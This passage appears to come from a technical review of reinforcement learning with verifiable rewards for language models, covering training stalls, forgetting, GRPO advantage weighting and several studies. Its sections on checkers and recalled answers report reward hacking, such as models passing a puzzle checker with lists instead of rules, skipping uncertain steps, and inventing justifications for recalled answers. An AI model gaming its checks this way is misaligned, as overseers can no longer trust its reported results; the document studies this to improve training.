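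These waits are plateaus near a saddle point. Some small changes there still improve the policy, so it is not a local optimum, and the agent in the toy problem does escape. The plateaus disappeared when Schaul and colleagues gave each situation its own parameters, or when the agent learned from random actions or correct answers. The toy problem therefore shows that the two conditions together can cause a stall. However, its tasks are designed to conflict, whereas two mathematics problems may not, and Schaul and colleagues note that many deep reinforcement learning systems show no plateaus. The toy agent also follows the average gradient exactly, but a language model that samples eight rollouts per problem gets no signal from most groups of rollouts on a hard problem, so it could stall for even longer.

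Qu and colleagues tested whether including easy problems in training hinders a language model's progress on hard ones. They collected 256 hard problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed to solve in 128 attempts each, and 256 easy problems that it solved about 30% of the time. They trained the model on the hard problems alone or together with easy ones. The table's hard-set scores are for problems the model trained on, while AIME 2025 is a separate benchmark.

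| Training problems | Hard set, pass@1 | Hard set, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.57% | 7.42% | 48.13% |
| 256 hard | 13.55% | 32.89% | 49.58% |
| 256 hard and 256 easy | 8.22% | 23.81% | 57.19% |
| 256 hard and about 1,000 easy | 2.24% | 25.12% | 61.88% |

The starting model scores above zero on the hard set, so it could already solve some of these problems, though only rarely. A problem that the model solves 0.57% of the time has a 48% chance of going unsolved in 128 attempts. Training on the hard set alone could build on these rare successes.

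Adding easy problems reduced the gains on the hard set but did not eliminate them. With about 1,000 easy problems, pass@1 dropped much further than pass@16, so the model could still find many of the solutions, but less reliably. AIME accuracy rose instead and was highest with the most easy problems. A developer who cared mainly about AIME would therefore prefer the mixture with the lowest pass@1 on the hard set.

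Progress on the hard problems may also have been weaker in the mixtures because those problems got a smaller share of the training. If every run had the same number of steps, each hard problem received half as many rollouts in the even mixture as in the hard-only run, and about a fifth as many in the larger mixture. But fewer rollouts alone should only have slowed progress, whereas pass@32 on the hard set levelled off in the even mixture while it kept rising in the hard-only run.

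A smaller experiment by Qu and colleagues answers this objection better. They trained the model on one hard problem and one easy problem. The easy problem was either closely related to the hard one or unrelated, judging by the similarity of their texts, and both easy problems were about equally difficult for the starting model. The model quickly mastered the unrelated easy problem, but it then took much longer to learn the hard one than when it trained on the hard one alone. With the related problem, it learned the hard one sooner than with the unrelated one. Both pairings divided the rollouts in the same way, so a smaller share of training cannot explain the difference between them.

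The experiment is good evidence of interference for this one hard problem. Whether related problems help is less clear. The paper's main text reports that the related problem slightly sped up learning compared with the hard problem alone, but a figure caption reports the reverse. With only one hard problem, the results also depend heavily on when the model first solves it by luck. Learning on the hard problem was slower but did not stop for good, which fits a plateau better than a local optimum.

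Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, looked for interference in ordinary training runs on about 40,000 mathematics problems. They used Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. To a first approximation, a training step on one solution changes the log-probability of another by

η K A

where η is the learning rate, A is the advantage of the solution in the training step, and K is the dot product of the two solutions' gradients. If K is negative, rewarding one solution makes the other less likely. The team saved solutions from the base models and tracked the probability of the correct ones. These became less likely as training went on, and after about 300 steps pass@256 was below the base model's. Pairs of checkpoints with more interference between them also showed a larger loss of pass@128.

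That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because both changes tend to grow with the time between two checkpoints. A saved solution can also become less likely just because the model now words its correct answers differently.

### Problems that stay unsolved despite successes

Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, found many hard problems that models failed to learn even with extra correct rollouts, so a lack of successes is not the whole difficulty. They called a problem hard if the model initially solved it less than 10% of the time, and unlearnable if the model produced correct rollouts during training but still solved it less than 10% of the time at the end. The table gives shares of the hard problems in each model's training set.

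| Model | Never a correct rollout | Correct rollouts, not learned | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 23.5% | 30.2% | 25.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 37.7% | 21.9% | 31.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 47.2% | 16.7% | 14.2% |

The rows do not add up to 100% because a problem counted as learned or not learned only if three separate runs agreed.

Chen, He and Zhao then tried to close the gap between learnable and unlearnable problems by removing its usual suspected causes. They made every group contain exactly one correct rollout, and replayed earlier successes where the model had not produced a new one. In other runs they used groups of 64 rollouts, loosened GRPO's clipping, removed the KL penalty, or fine-tuned the model on correct solutions from another model. None of these changes closed the gap. Interference between correct and incorrect rollouts on the same problem did not explain it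 either.

In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the gradients from correct rollouts on unlearnable problems were not very similar to those from other problems, so progress on other problems was unlikely to carry over. Even similar problems that GPT-5 wrote, which the same strategy could solve, did not help much. GPT-5-mini also gave low scores to the reasoning in the correct rollouts on unlearnable problems, so some of those successes were probably accidental.

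Chen, He and Zhao conclude that the model's internal representations of these problems are poor and that reinforcement learning can hardly repair them. The failed fixes show that a shortage of successes is not the only obstacle. The conclusion about representations is less secure, since faulty reasoning in the sampled rollouts could also produce unusual gradients. The models were also not at a strict local optimum on all of these problems, because longer training sharply raised the reward on some of them, though validation accuracy dropped at the same time.

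### Primacy bias

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) suggest in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* that pretraining itself makes hard problems difficult to learn later. Primacy bias is a network's tendency to stay with what it learned first. To test the idea in a controlled setting, they pretrained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and made some digits much more common than others, so that common digits served as easy problems and rare ones as hard problems. The frequency of the i-th most common digit was proportional to 1/i^1.2, so the most common made up about 41% of the examples and the rarest under 3%. They then trained the network with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 for the correct digit.

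Coverage fell when the pretrained network trained on mostly common digits or an even mixture. Training on mostly rare digits raised coverage at first, but coverage later fell as the network got worse at the common ones. Coverage did not fall in networks that started from random weights. When the pretraining data were more uneven, the network took longer to learn the rare digits and fewer of its parameters changed.

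Because the team varied the pretraining directly, the experiment shows that pretraining caused the loss of coverage in this network. But the network only chooses one of ten labels and does no reasoning. With only ten labels, coverage mostly measures whether the network still gives each one a reasonable chance, which is much simpler than finding a proof.

Nguyen and colleagues could not vary the pretraining of large language models, so they compared how much training had changed the behaviour of six released models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, four trained with RLVR and two with supervised fine-tuning. They compared each trained model with a linear approximation, which starts from the model before that stage of training and assumes that its outputs keep changing at their initial rate as the parameters change. The KL divergence between the trained model and the approximation was 0.04 to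 0.125 for the RLVR models, against 12.7 and 17.9 for the supervised ones. Internal activations also changed less under RLVR. Researchers call this the lazy regime, in which a network adjusts how it uses its existing features but hardly learns new ones.

The measurements are good evidence that these RLVR models stayed close to their starting points, but they do not show that staying close prevents a model from learning hard problems. A linear approximation works better for small changes of any kind, and supervised training on text from elsewhere would probably change a model more. A model near its starting point might be in a local optimum or on a plateau, or it might have needed only small changes to do better.

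Nguyen and colleagues next compared training on hard and easy problems. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the 7,500 problems of the MATH training set, discarded the problems that the trained model never solved in 64 attempts, and sorted the rest by how often it solved them. "Hard" problems are therefore those the model rarely solved even after training, excluding those it never solved. They then trained fresh copies of the original model on different parts of the sorted list, and repeated the comparison of hard and full training sets with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The table shows pass@128, with the Qwen runs measured after 512 steps.

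| Model and training set | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, before training | 68.77% | 53.91% | 94.31% |
| Qwen, full set | 67.87% | 48.83% | 93.24% |
| Qwen, easy problems | 66.38% | 49.18% | 92.47% |
| Qwen, hard problems | 69.87% | 52.98% | 94.51% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, before training | 61.01% | 51.37% | 91.30% |
| Llama, full set | 50.36% | 51.04% | 83.4% |
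| Llama, hard problems | 57.8% | 51.61% | 89.1% |

In both models and on all three benchmarks, training on hard problems preserved more coverage than training on the full set. The evidence that it expanded coverage is much weaker. The Qwen model gained 1.1 points on OlympiadBench but only one problem out of 500 on MATH-500, and it lost almost a point on Minerva. The Llama model ended below its starting point on two of the three benchmarks. Each figure comes from a single run, so differences of about a point could be due to chance.

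Hard problems might also preserve coverage simply because they change the model less. Nguyen and colleagues found that hard problems produced smaller gradients than easy ones, and the model's reward on them barely improved. A model that changes less will keep more of its original abilities, whatever the training problems teach it.

### Forgetting after long training on hard problems

To test whether longer training would help, Nguyen and colleagues extended the hard-only Qwen run from 512 to 2,048 steps. Overall pass@k got worse, and average accuracy on MATH-500 fell as the model forgot problems it had solved easily before. Yet pass@128 kept rising on the test problems that the original model had never solved. The run on the full training set showed no comparable rise, which makes it less likely that the gains were lucky successes among many attempts.

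As in the overtraining experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a single coverage score shows only the net effect of these gains and losses. The losses can easily outweigh the gains on a benchmark where the original model already solves nearly everything, but the model has little to forget on an unfamiliar kind of task. Nguyen and colleagues use this difference to explain why long RLVR runs have expanded coverage on some puzzles but reduced it in mathematics. The explanation fits their results, but they did not run the same experiment on unfamiliar tasks.

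The forgetting can happen without a local optimum because the easy problems are missing from the training set. The model loses no reward when it gets worse at them, so the objective does not correct the decline. This is over-optimisation even though the verifier is perfectly accurate, because the reward covers too few problems. Nguyen and colleagues also found that the linear approximation became less accurate during the longer run, and they take this as a sign that the model was leaving the lazy regime and overwriting old features. That remains an interpretation, since the two changes happened together and neither has been shown to cause the other. Many passes over a small set of problems can also cause ordinary overfitting, though overfitting alone would not explain the improvement on unseen problems that the original model could not solve.

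Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ReSI-Math*, observed a more extreme case when they trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads text and images, on three problems, one at a time. They used 16 rollouts per step and no KL penalty. At the end, the model solved the second and third problems in all 16 attempts but the first in only 11. They then trained it on the first problem again. After 200 steps it solved that problem in all 16 attempts, but its score on a family of four related geometry problems, which included the second and third training problems, had fallen from 64 correct attempts out of 64 to 23.

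Most of the drop in the family's score came before the first problem improved. After 25 steps, the family's score had already fallen to 22 out of 64, while the first problem was at 10 out of 16, no better than before. The drop was therefore not simply a side effect of relearning a solution. Performance outside the family fell much less. Correct answers on 192 development problems went from 150 to 144, and average accuracy on the two full test sets went from 80.16% to 78.47%.

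Such drastic forgetting may depend on the unusual training method. An ordinary batch contains many problems, and if the geometry family had been among them, any drop in its score would have produced failed rollouts, and the updates would have pushed the model to recover. The effect also varied with the model. The 2-billion-parameter version still solved its first problem in all 16 attempts after training on two more. The 4-billion-parameter version got worse at the problem it was training on. Its score on the second problem fell from 10 out of 16 to 0 within 200 steps, while its score on the third, which it had not yet trained on, rose from 5 to 13. Crowding out cannot explain that failure, because no other problem was contributing to the updates.

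## How rare successes and weak checkers reward the wrong method

A model can start learning to solve a hard problem only after it first succeeds, and that success may be a fluke. GRPO gives a rare correct rollout the same large weight whether the model guessed the answer or derived it soundly.

### The weight of a lone success

The advantages of about +2.65 for a lone success in eight and −0.38 for each failure follow from a general formula. If n₊ rollouts in a group are correct and n₋ are wrong, the advantages are

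correct: √(n₋ / n₊)

wrong: −√(n₊ / n₋)

Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, point out that only the two counts appear in these formulas, so the content of a rollout has no effect on its weight. A lone success in a group of eight gets 2.65 times the weight of a success in an evenly split group, and a lone success in a group of 16 gets 3.87 times. GRPO's clipping hardly reduces this extra weight, because it limits changes in probability and does not change the advantage.

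Part of the extra weight comes from dividing by the standard deviation. Without the division, a lone success would get an advantage of 0.875 and each of four successes 0.5, a ratio of only 1.75. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) leaves the division out because it makes a correct rollout's advantage grow as √((1 − p)/p), where p is the model's success rate on the problem. The formula has no upper limit as p approaches zero, but in practice the group size sets one. For very large groups, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the division weights a small improvement in p by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 32 at 0.1%.

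Giving a rare success a large weight is useful when its reasoning is sound, because the model needs to learn from it. But the positive part of the update then depends on a single rollout. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) shows that such an update is noisy, since no other successes average out that rollout's peculiarities. If the rollout skips a step or contains two errors that cancel out, training reinforces those too.

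Judges that give partial credit can cause the same problem even when every rollout is wrong. As *CoRPO* (2025) explains, a wrong rollout gets a positive advantage whenever its score is above the group's average, which is common on difficult tasks. Suppose all eight rollouts are wrong, and the judge scores seven of them −1 and one −0.8. Dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the difference in scale, so the slightly better failure gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone correct answer. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that dropping this division improved results when a learned reward model gave noisy scores, but made little difference when rewards were sparse and accurate. A lucky guess falls between these cases because the reward is accurate about the answer but is poor evidence about the method.

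### When most successes are guesses

In an invented example, a model guesses the answer to a hard problem correctly in 2% of rollouts and derives it validly in 0.1%. About 95% of the rewarded rollouts are therefore guesses. Roughly 16% of groups of eight contain a success, usually a single guess. That guess gets a normalised advantage of +2.65, while a derivation in the same group that goes wrong only in its last line gets −0.38.

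A 2% guessing rate is plausible. Wang and colleagues sorted the answers in the MATH training set and found that 56% of the problems have answers from a fairly small range. About a quarter have a whole-number answer between −10 and 10, and a random guess within that range is correct 4.8% of the time. The answer "2" is correct for 2.7% of all problems. The ten most common answers cover 20.6%, so picking one of them at random would succeed about 2% of the time (the paper wrongly gives 20.6% as the accuracy of this method).

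More of the easiest MATH problems (69%) than the hardest (46%) have answers from a small range. Guessing still matters more on hard problems, because the model rarely derives the answer and lucky guesses make up a larger share of the rewarded rollouts. By contrast, if a model derives the answer in 50% of its rollouts and guesses it in another 2%, the guesses make up less than 4% of the rewarded rollouts.

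*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that RLVR still favours sound reasoning, because sound reasoning is more likely to reach the correct answer and so gets a higher advantage on average. This holds in the invented case. If every rollout without a valid derivation is a guess, guesses succeed 2% of the time, slightly below the group's average of 2.1%, so training slightly discourages guessing on average.

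However, training can still reinforce a particular guess. If the answer is 40, a rollout that just writes "40" earns the reward every time. The model can learn to write 40 for this problem without getting better at guessing. Guessing 40 starts out 20 times as likely as deriving it, and the loop that favours the more common of two correct routes then widens that gap. The risk grows with each pass through the training set, because the same guess is right every time.

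To test whether the weight itself matters, Wang and colleagues used SignBalance, a method that gives every correct rollout the same advantage regardless of how many others succeed. When they trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on MATH, SignBalance averaged 36.6% accuracy across eight benchmarks, against 34.2% for GRPO. It did better on AQuA, a multiple-choice test (35.4% against 29.5%), but worse on MATH-500 (53.6% against 56.6%). With Qwen2.5-3B and a different set of benchmarks, SignBalance averaged 43.8% and GRPO 42.8%.

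The larger gains on multiple-choice tests fit the explanation. But SignBalance does not distinguish guesses from derivations, and in the hypothetical example 95% of rewarded rollouts would still be guesses. It only stops a rare success from outweighing a common one, so it may lower the weight of a rare valid derivation as much as that of a rare lucky guess.

### Training on easy, medium and hard problems

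*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) examined what happens when models train on problems they rarely solve. The researchers sampled eight rollouts per problem from each base model on the MATH training set. A problem was easy if all eight were correct, hard if none were, and medium otherwise. They aimed to exclude problems with no successes even in much larger samples, because a group of rollouts with identical rewards has zero advantage. They trained each model with GRPO on one difficulty level at a time. The table shows average single-attempt accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

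| Training problems | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 30.9% | 36.1% | 21.3% |
| All | 37.6% | 46.7% | 20.8% |
| Easy | 33.6% | 43.0% | 20.8% |
| Medium | 38.1% | 47.6% | 21.3% |
| Hard | 31.9% | 35.5% | 19.7% |

Training on hard problems gave the worst result for all three models and left two of them scoring lower than before training. Training on medium-difficulty problems gave the best result, but it beat training on the full set by at most one point. One of the benchmarks, the 2024 AIME, has only 30 problems, so a single answer there changes the average score by 0.67 points. None of the training sets improved the DeepSeek model.

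In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, training on hard problems preserved more coverage than training on the full set. The two findings are compatible because coverage over 128 attempts can hold up while accuracy on one attempt stops improving, and because Nguyen and colleagues left out problems that even their trained model never solved.

#### One problem at a time

To isolate the effect of individual problems, the researchers picked ten from each group and trained a separate copy of the model on each problem. The table summarises the 30 runs, again as average accuracy on the five benchmarks.

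| Problem used for training | Mean of ten runs | Lowest run | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 31.1% | – | – |
| Easy | 35.1% | 33.4% | 36.2% |
| Medium | 35.5% | 33.9% | 37.6% |
| Hard | 32.6% | 26.0% | 39.8% |

Both the best and the worst run used a hard problem. The best run's problem may not have been hard, since its recorded success rate started at 43%. A model that solves a problem that often will still fail it eight times in a row about 1% of the time, so this will happen with some problems in a set of thousands. The models trained on three other hard problems never earned a reward and stayed near their starting accuracy. In the remaining six runs, the success rate on the training problem rose from 2% or less to nearly 100%, but the benchmark average was only 31.8%, and two of the six ended below the starting model.

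Even the gains may not come entirely from better reasoning. Scores on the Minerva benchmark rose by more than five points in all 27 runs that earned any reward, including the run that did worst overall. A simple change, such as a more consistent answer format, could explain part of this rise.

The researchers also tracked the KL divergence from the starting model in one example run per group. The model needed a much larger KL divergence to earn the same reward on the hard problem as on the easy and medium problems, and the extra change did not necessarily help elsewhere.

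In one harmful problem, the model was supposed to find an angle using two parallel lines, a 130° angle and a right angle, but it earned the reward by writing only the boxed answer, 40. Over 58 training steps, its average response on the benchmarks shrank from 511 tokens to 46. Accuracy fell from 65.0% to 48.4% on MATH-500 and from 39.8% to 25.3% on AMC, a set of school competition problems. Most of the shortening happened in the first 20 steps, before the main fall in accuracy. The model had learned to leave out the working on other problems too, including those where it needed the working.

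Some of the harmful problems had faulty answer keys. In one problem about how much a man spent on pills over 14 days, the correct answer is $574, but the recorded answer is $41, the cost for one day. The problem looks hard because the checker rejects correct solutions. A rollout earns the reward only by giving the one-day cost, and GRPO weights it as heavily as any other rare success.

#### Changes inside the model

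The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to look for changes inside the model. A language model represents each token internally as a long list of numbers, and a single number rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to represent this list with a few "features" from a large set, and to reconstruct the list from them. Because only a few features are active at a time, researchers can often tell what each one responds to.

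The team used a version that encourages some features to stay stable across neighbouring tokens. They trained it on one layer of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model after ordinary training on the full set, then applied it unchanged to the models trained on easy, medium and hard problems. They scored each feature by how much more active it was on words typical of reasoning than on other words.

The scores of 35 features rose strongly only in training on hard problems, compared with 5 for easy problems and 4 for medium ones. Training on hard problems also suppressed more reasoning features than training on easy or medium ones. In the single-problem runs, easy problems strengthened a feature that responds to the equals sign in short calculations, and medium problems strengthened one that responds to words such as "substituting" and "simplifying". Hard problems strengthened a feature that responds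 to "therefore" and "so", which appear in both valid and invalid explanations.

These results are only suggestive. Some of the features that rose only with hard problems promote words such as "implies" and "assume", which belong in good proofs. The researchers link the connecting words to longer explanations, but responses became much shorter in the geometry run, so hard problems do not always have the same effect. The method also identifies reasoning by vocabulary, which is a weak test of whether an argument is valid.

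### Correct answers with faulty working

Lucky guesses are an extreme case of a common problem, in which a model reaches the correct answer through faulty reasoning. *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found faulty reasoning in 20% to 40% of correct rollouts from three models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, using Qwen3-32B as the judge. It was most common on problems that a model seldom solved. The exact share depends on the judge, and some smaller judges marked harmless details such as unsimplified fractions as errors.

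When Ding and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a reward based only on the final answer, accuracy on the training problems rose steadily, but the share of rollouts with correct answers that had faulty working stayed at about 30%. The theoretical argument that RLVR favours sound reasoning would suggest that this share should fall.

When training treated correct answers with faulty working as failures, the model improved more slowly at first but ended with higher accuracy on the 2024 AIME. Rewarding these answers had apparently helped the model early on but held it back later.

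Their method, FAPO, tries to keep the early benefit. It gives +1 for a correct answer with sound working, 0 for a correct answer with faulty working, and −1 for a wrong answer. If a group has five sound solutions, one faulty one and two wrong answers, the average reward is 0.375 and the faulty solution gets an advantage of about −0.44. But if the other seven rollouts are all wrong, a lone faulty success still gets an advantage of +2.65, because 0 is above the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation scales the difference back up. FAPO discourages faulty working once a model can solve a problem properly, but it still reinforces a lucky guess on a problem the model hardly ever solves.

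Ding and colleagues trained a judge with 4 billion parameters to detect the errors, which added less than 20% to the training time. Qwen2.5 models of 7 and 32 billion parameters trained with the judge did better than those trained with the ordinary reward on two years of AIME problems and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. However, checking the working made a new kind of reward hacking possible. When the researchers based the reward on the proportion of correct steps before the first error, the model learned to leave out steps it was unsure of.

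### A checker that accepts a list instead of a rule

In the cases so far, the final answer was usually right even when the working was bad, but a checker can also accept an answer that does not do what the task asks. In the train puzzles that Helff and colleagues used, the model has to find a rule for which trains are eastbound and write it as a short logic program. The checker accepts any program that labels every train correctly, so some models could pass by simply listing the eastbound trains. GPT-5 produced a less obvious version, a rule that a train is eastbound if it has any of several particular cars.

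To detect the lists, Helff and colleagues gave every train and car a new name, left properties such as colour unchanged, and checked the same answer again. A rule such as "it carries a red car" still works after the renaming, but a list fails because it refers to names such as "train0" that no longer exist. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed the original check and failed the renamed one. The test needs only the model's answer, so it also works on commercial models whose internals are not public.

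Sixteen models or model settings attempted 1,000 puzzles at 20 levels of difficulty. There were 40 shortcuts in levels 1 to 10 and 458 in levels 11 to 20. About three-quarters came from one small model, GPT-5 Nano, but the others also took far more shortcuts on the harder puzzles, with roughly 4 in the lower levels and 128 in the upper ones. On the 250 hardest puzzles, GPT-5 Nano found a valid rule for 3% and passed the original check with a shortcut on 74%.

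More computing time also led to more shortcuts. GPT-5 Mini produced none at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and 84 at high. The eight models that Helff and colleagues classed as trained without RLVR produced none, even though they failed most of the hardest puzzles, so difficulty alone does not explain the shortcuts. But two Olmo 3 models trained with RLVR also produced none, and the researchers had to presume how OpenAI had trained its models.

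A controlled experiment gives better evidence that the checker can cause the behaviour. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO on the train puzzles for about 500 steps. One copy earned its reward from the original checker and the other from the check with renamed trains. The researchers scored both copies with both checkers throughout, with a maximum score of 10.

With the original checker, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The original score then kept rising while the renamed score levelled off, a clear case of over-optimisation, and the gap reached about 3.5 points by the end. With the stricter checker, the gap stayed near zero.

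Helff and colleagues tested only one family of tasks, and their controlled runs used a single model with 7 billion parameters. The renaming test catches only shortcuts that depend on names. A model could instead list an exact description of the cars in each eastbound train, and that list would pass the test. To catch this, a developer would need a further check, such as limiting the length of the rule or testing it on new trains.

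### Recalled answers

A model may also earn the reward by remembering the answer. Developers often reuse the same mathematics problems in pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. For example, the DeepScaleR training set includes AIME problems from 1984 to 2023, which have been on the internet for years.

In *To Reason or to Fabricate*, Lin, Zhang and Feng (2026) deliberately created this overlap to study it. They selected about 5,000 mathematics problems from DeepScaleR and about 5,000 medical questions from MedQA, leaving out any the model already solved more than half the time. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct mainly on the bare answers, with written solutions for only 20% of the problems. They then ran reinforcement learning on the same problems.

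Reinforcement learning raised average accuracy on six medical tests from 47.4% to 53.0%, but the written reasoning got worse. Gemini 3.1 Pro compared correct responses to the MedQA training questions and preferred those from before reinforcement learning. One question described an infection with the bacterium that causes whooping cough and asked how to culture it. The trained model named the wrong bacterium but still chose the correct culture medium, and it invented a reason why that medium suited the bacterium it had named. Measurements inside the model also suggested that it often had the answer before it wrote the reasoning.

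The proposed remedy, HIPPO, compares the model's reasoning with reasoning that starts from a known answer. For each correct rollout, the same model writes eight more responses with the answer included in the prompt. A small judge model compares the original rollout with each of these, and the rollout earns a bonus if it wins more than half the comparisons. The bonus counts a quarter as much as a correct answer.

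HIPPO raised the medical average to 55.4%. Its average over five mathematics and general reasoning tests was 55.5%, against 54.0% for ordinary reinforcement learning. Gemini also rated its explanations as better. The score on MedQA itself rose only from 61.2% to 61.7%, as one would expect if the main benefit is reasoning that carries over to other questions.

Fine-tuning on bare answers probably makes recall easier than ordinary pretraining does, so Lin and colleagues may have produced a stronger effect than developers would normally see. Because their comparison starts from a model that had already seen the answers, it shows that reinforcement learning made the explanations worse, but not how much of the decline was due to the overlap. The extra judge requires more computation, and a persuasive false explanation could still win the comparisons.

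Models can recall familiar rules, not just answers. *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewrote 472 MATH problems to state an unusual rule, such as doing addition before multiplication, which makes 2 + 3 × 4 equal 20 instead of 14. A Qwen2.5-7B model trained with rewards for final answers scored 79.2% on the original problems and 43.6% on the rewritten ones. When trained with rewards for individual steps, it scored 81.1% and 73.4%. Some models trained with final-answer rewards repeated the new rule correctly but then calculated in the usual order.

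Chen and colleagues explain this with a theory in which training favours a shortcut if it predicts the reward as well as real reasoning does and is much easier to learn. These are strong assumptions that come close to assuming the conclusion. The experiment gives useful evidence that rewarding steps helps, with similar results for Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3-8B. But it does not include the models before training in the comparison, so the answer-only reward may have left existing behaviour unchanged.

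### Different causes need different repairs

A model can earn the same reward on a problem by making a lucky guess, recalling the answer or exploiting the checker. These methods give different results when the problem or the checker changes.

| Test | Lucky guess | Recalled answer | Exploited checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same problem, new attempt | Usually fails | Usually passes | Usually passes |
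| New numbers, same checker | Usually fails | Usually fails | Usually passes |
| Same answer, stricter checker | Passes | Passes | Fails |

The remedy for guessing is to use problems whose answers are hard to guess, or to check the working. Replacing a four-option question with an open one, for example, removes the 25% chance of success from a random choice. A stricter check of the final answer would not help, because the guessed answer is correct. Sampling larger groups of responses would make a valid derivation more likely to appear alongside the correct guesses, but the derivation would still get the same advantage as each of those guesses.

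Recall can be countered with new problems or changed numbers, which make a memorised answer useless. When new problems are scarce, a comparison like HIPPO's may help, although it is based on the written explanation and cannot show how the model found the answer.

New problems do little to stop a model from exploiting a checker. The developer has to fix the checker, as Helff and colleagues did by renaming the trains, or correct the answer key if the fault is there.

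One kind of shortcut can also turn into another during training. In the geometry run, the model probably first reached 40 by luck. After many updates on the same problem, it reliably produced 40 from recall. Changing the angles between passes through the training set would have made the old answer wrong before the model could memorise it.

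## Why a method learned in training can fail on new tasks

A model can earn its reward by learning the intended method, then stop using that method when the task changes. This can happen without any shortcut or faulty checker, so nothing looks wrong during training. The failure appears only on out-of-distribution tasks, which differ from the training tasks in a stated way.

### Working backwards from an output

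In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) built a task that makes a model's method easy to see. They showed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the code of a function that turns one string of digits into another, gave it an output, and asked for different inputs that produce that output. The functions are many-to-one, so several inputs can give the same output. The checker ran the function on each answer and gave credit for every distinct correct one.

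One of the functions takes the difference between each digit and the next, ignoring the sign, and then compares the last digit with the first. Suppose the output is 1234, and call the unknown input abcd. Then

|a − b| = 1, |b − c| = 2, |c − d| = 3, |d − a| = 4

The rises and falls from a to b, c, d and back to a must cancel out, so 1 and 4 must go one way and 2 and 3 the other. Starting at 1 and going down, up, up and down gives 1025. Starting at 4 and going up, down, down and up gives 4530.

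Pang and Wang call this method derivation because equations determine most of the digits. The alternative, enumeration, is to guess whole strings and check each one. Only 10 of the 10,000 four-digit strings produce 1234, so a model guessing at random would need about 1,000 tries to find one. Each additional digit multiplies the number of possible strings by ten but adds only one equation.

The training set contained 50,000 tasks based on 18 functions, with outputs of four to six digits and two inputs to find. Pang and Wang trained the model with GRPO for 200 steps, using 16 rollouts per task and no KL penalty. When they tested it on six new functions with everything else unchanged, it scored about 91% and used derivation in 85% of its responses. It had therefore learned more than the 18 functions, although the new ones shared some building blocks with them. Another language model, Gemini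 3.0 Flash, labelled the method used in each response, and its labels matched human labels in 96 of 100 cases.

Pang and Wang also made the tasks harder in four ways. They asked for three to six inputs, lengthened the outputs to between six and ten digits, did both, or used functions whose inputs and outputs have different lengths. Asking for more inputs had little effect, and accuracy stayed above 80%. On the three harder variants, the share of responses that used derivation fell below 50%. Accuracy was lowest, at 6%, on the functions that change the length. In most failures, the model tried one string after another until it ran out of tokens.

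### Adding one-to-one functions

Pang and Wang found a remedy by training another copy of the model on a mixture in which half the tasks used one-to-one functions, where each output has exactly one input. One such function reverses the string and adds 1 to every digit, with 9 becoming 0. If the output is 5830, subtracting 1 from each digit gives 4729, and reversing that gives the only possible input, 9274.

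Both copies scored 91% to 92% on new functions of the familiar kind, so an ordinary held-out test would not have revealed a difference between them. The table shows their results on functions that change the length, averaged over three runs.

| Training tasks | Accuracy | Responses using derivation |
|---|---|---|
| Many-to-one functions only | 5.3% | 48.3% |
| Half many-to-one, half one-to-one | 21.7% | 93.3% |

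Adding one-to-one tasks helped even though they ask for a single answer and so resemble the test less than the original training tasks do. Adding the same number of new many-to-one functions did not help, so greater variety does not explain the benefit. Greater difficulty is also an unlikely explanation, because rewards in the mixed run were lower at first but soon caught up. The mixture also did better when Pang and Wang repeated the experiment with a different set of many-to-one functions.

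More frequent derivation probably explains only part of the gain. Even if enumeration never succeeded, the first copy's derivations received only about 11% of the available credit (5.3 divided by 48.3). At that rate, using derivation in 93% of responses would have raised accuracy to about 10%, but it rose to 22%. Unless the first copy had been guessing on the easier tasks, the mixed training must also have made derivations more successful.

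When one-to-one tasks made up three-quarters of the training set, the model used derivation most often but was less accurate than with an even mixture. Pang and Wang read the responses to 128 problems on which the models disagreed. The model trained on more one-to-one tasks chose a sound method but made mistakes in carrying it out in 33% of cases, compared with 24% for the model trained on the even mixture. In 12% of cases it gave fewer answers than the problem required, probably because it had less practice at finding several. On one problem it set up the right equations, solved the first few, wrote that it would solve the rest "similarly", and then gave two wrong strings.

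### How far information per step explains the result

Pang and Wang explain the effect by the amount of information that each step of reasoning provides. If a problem has N possible answers and S of them are correct, finding a correct one takes

D = log₂(N / S)

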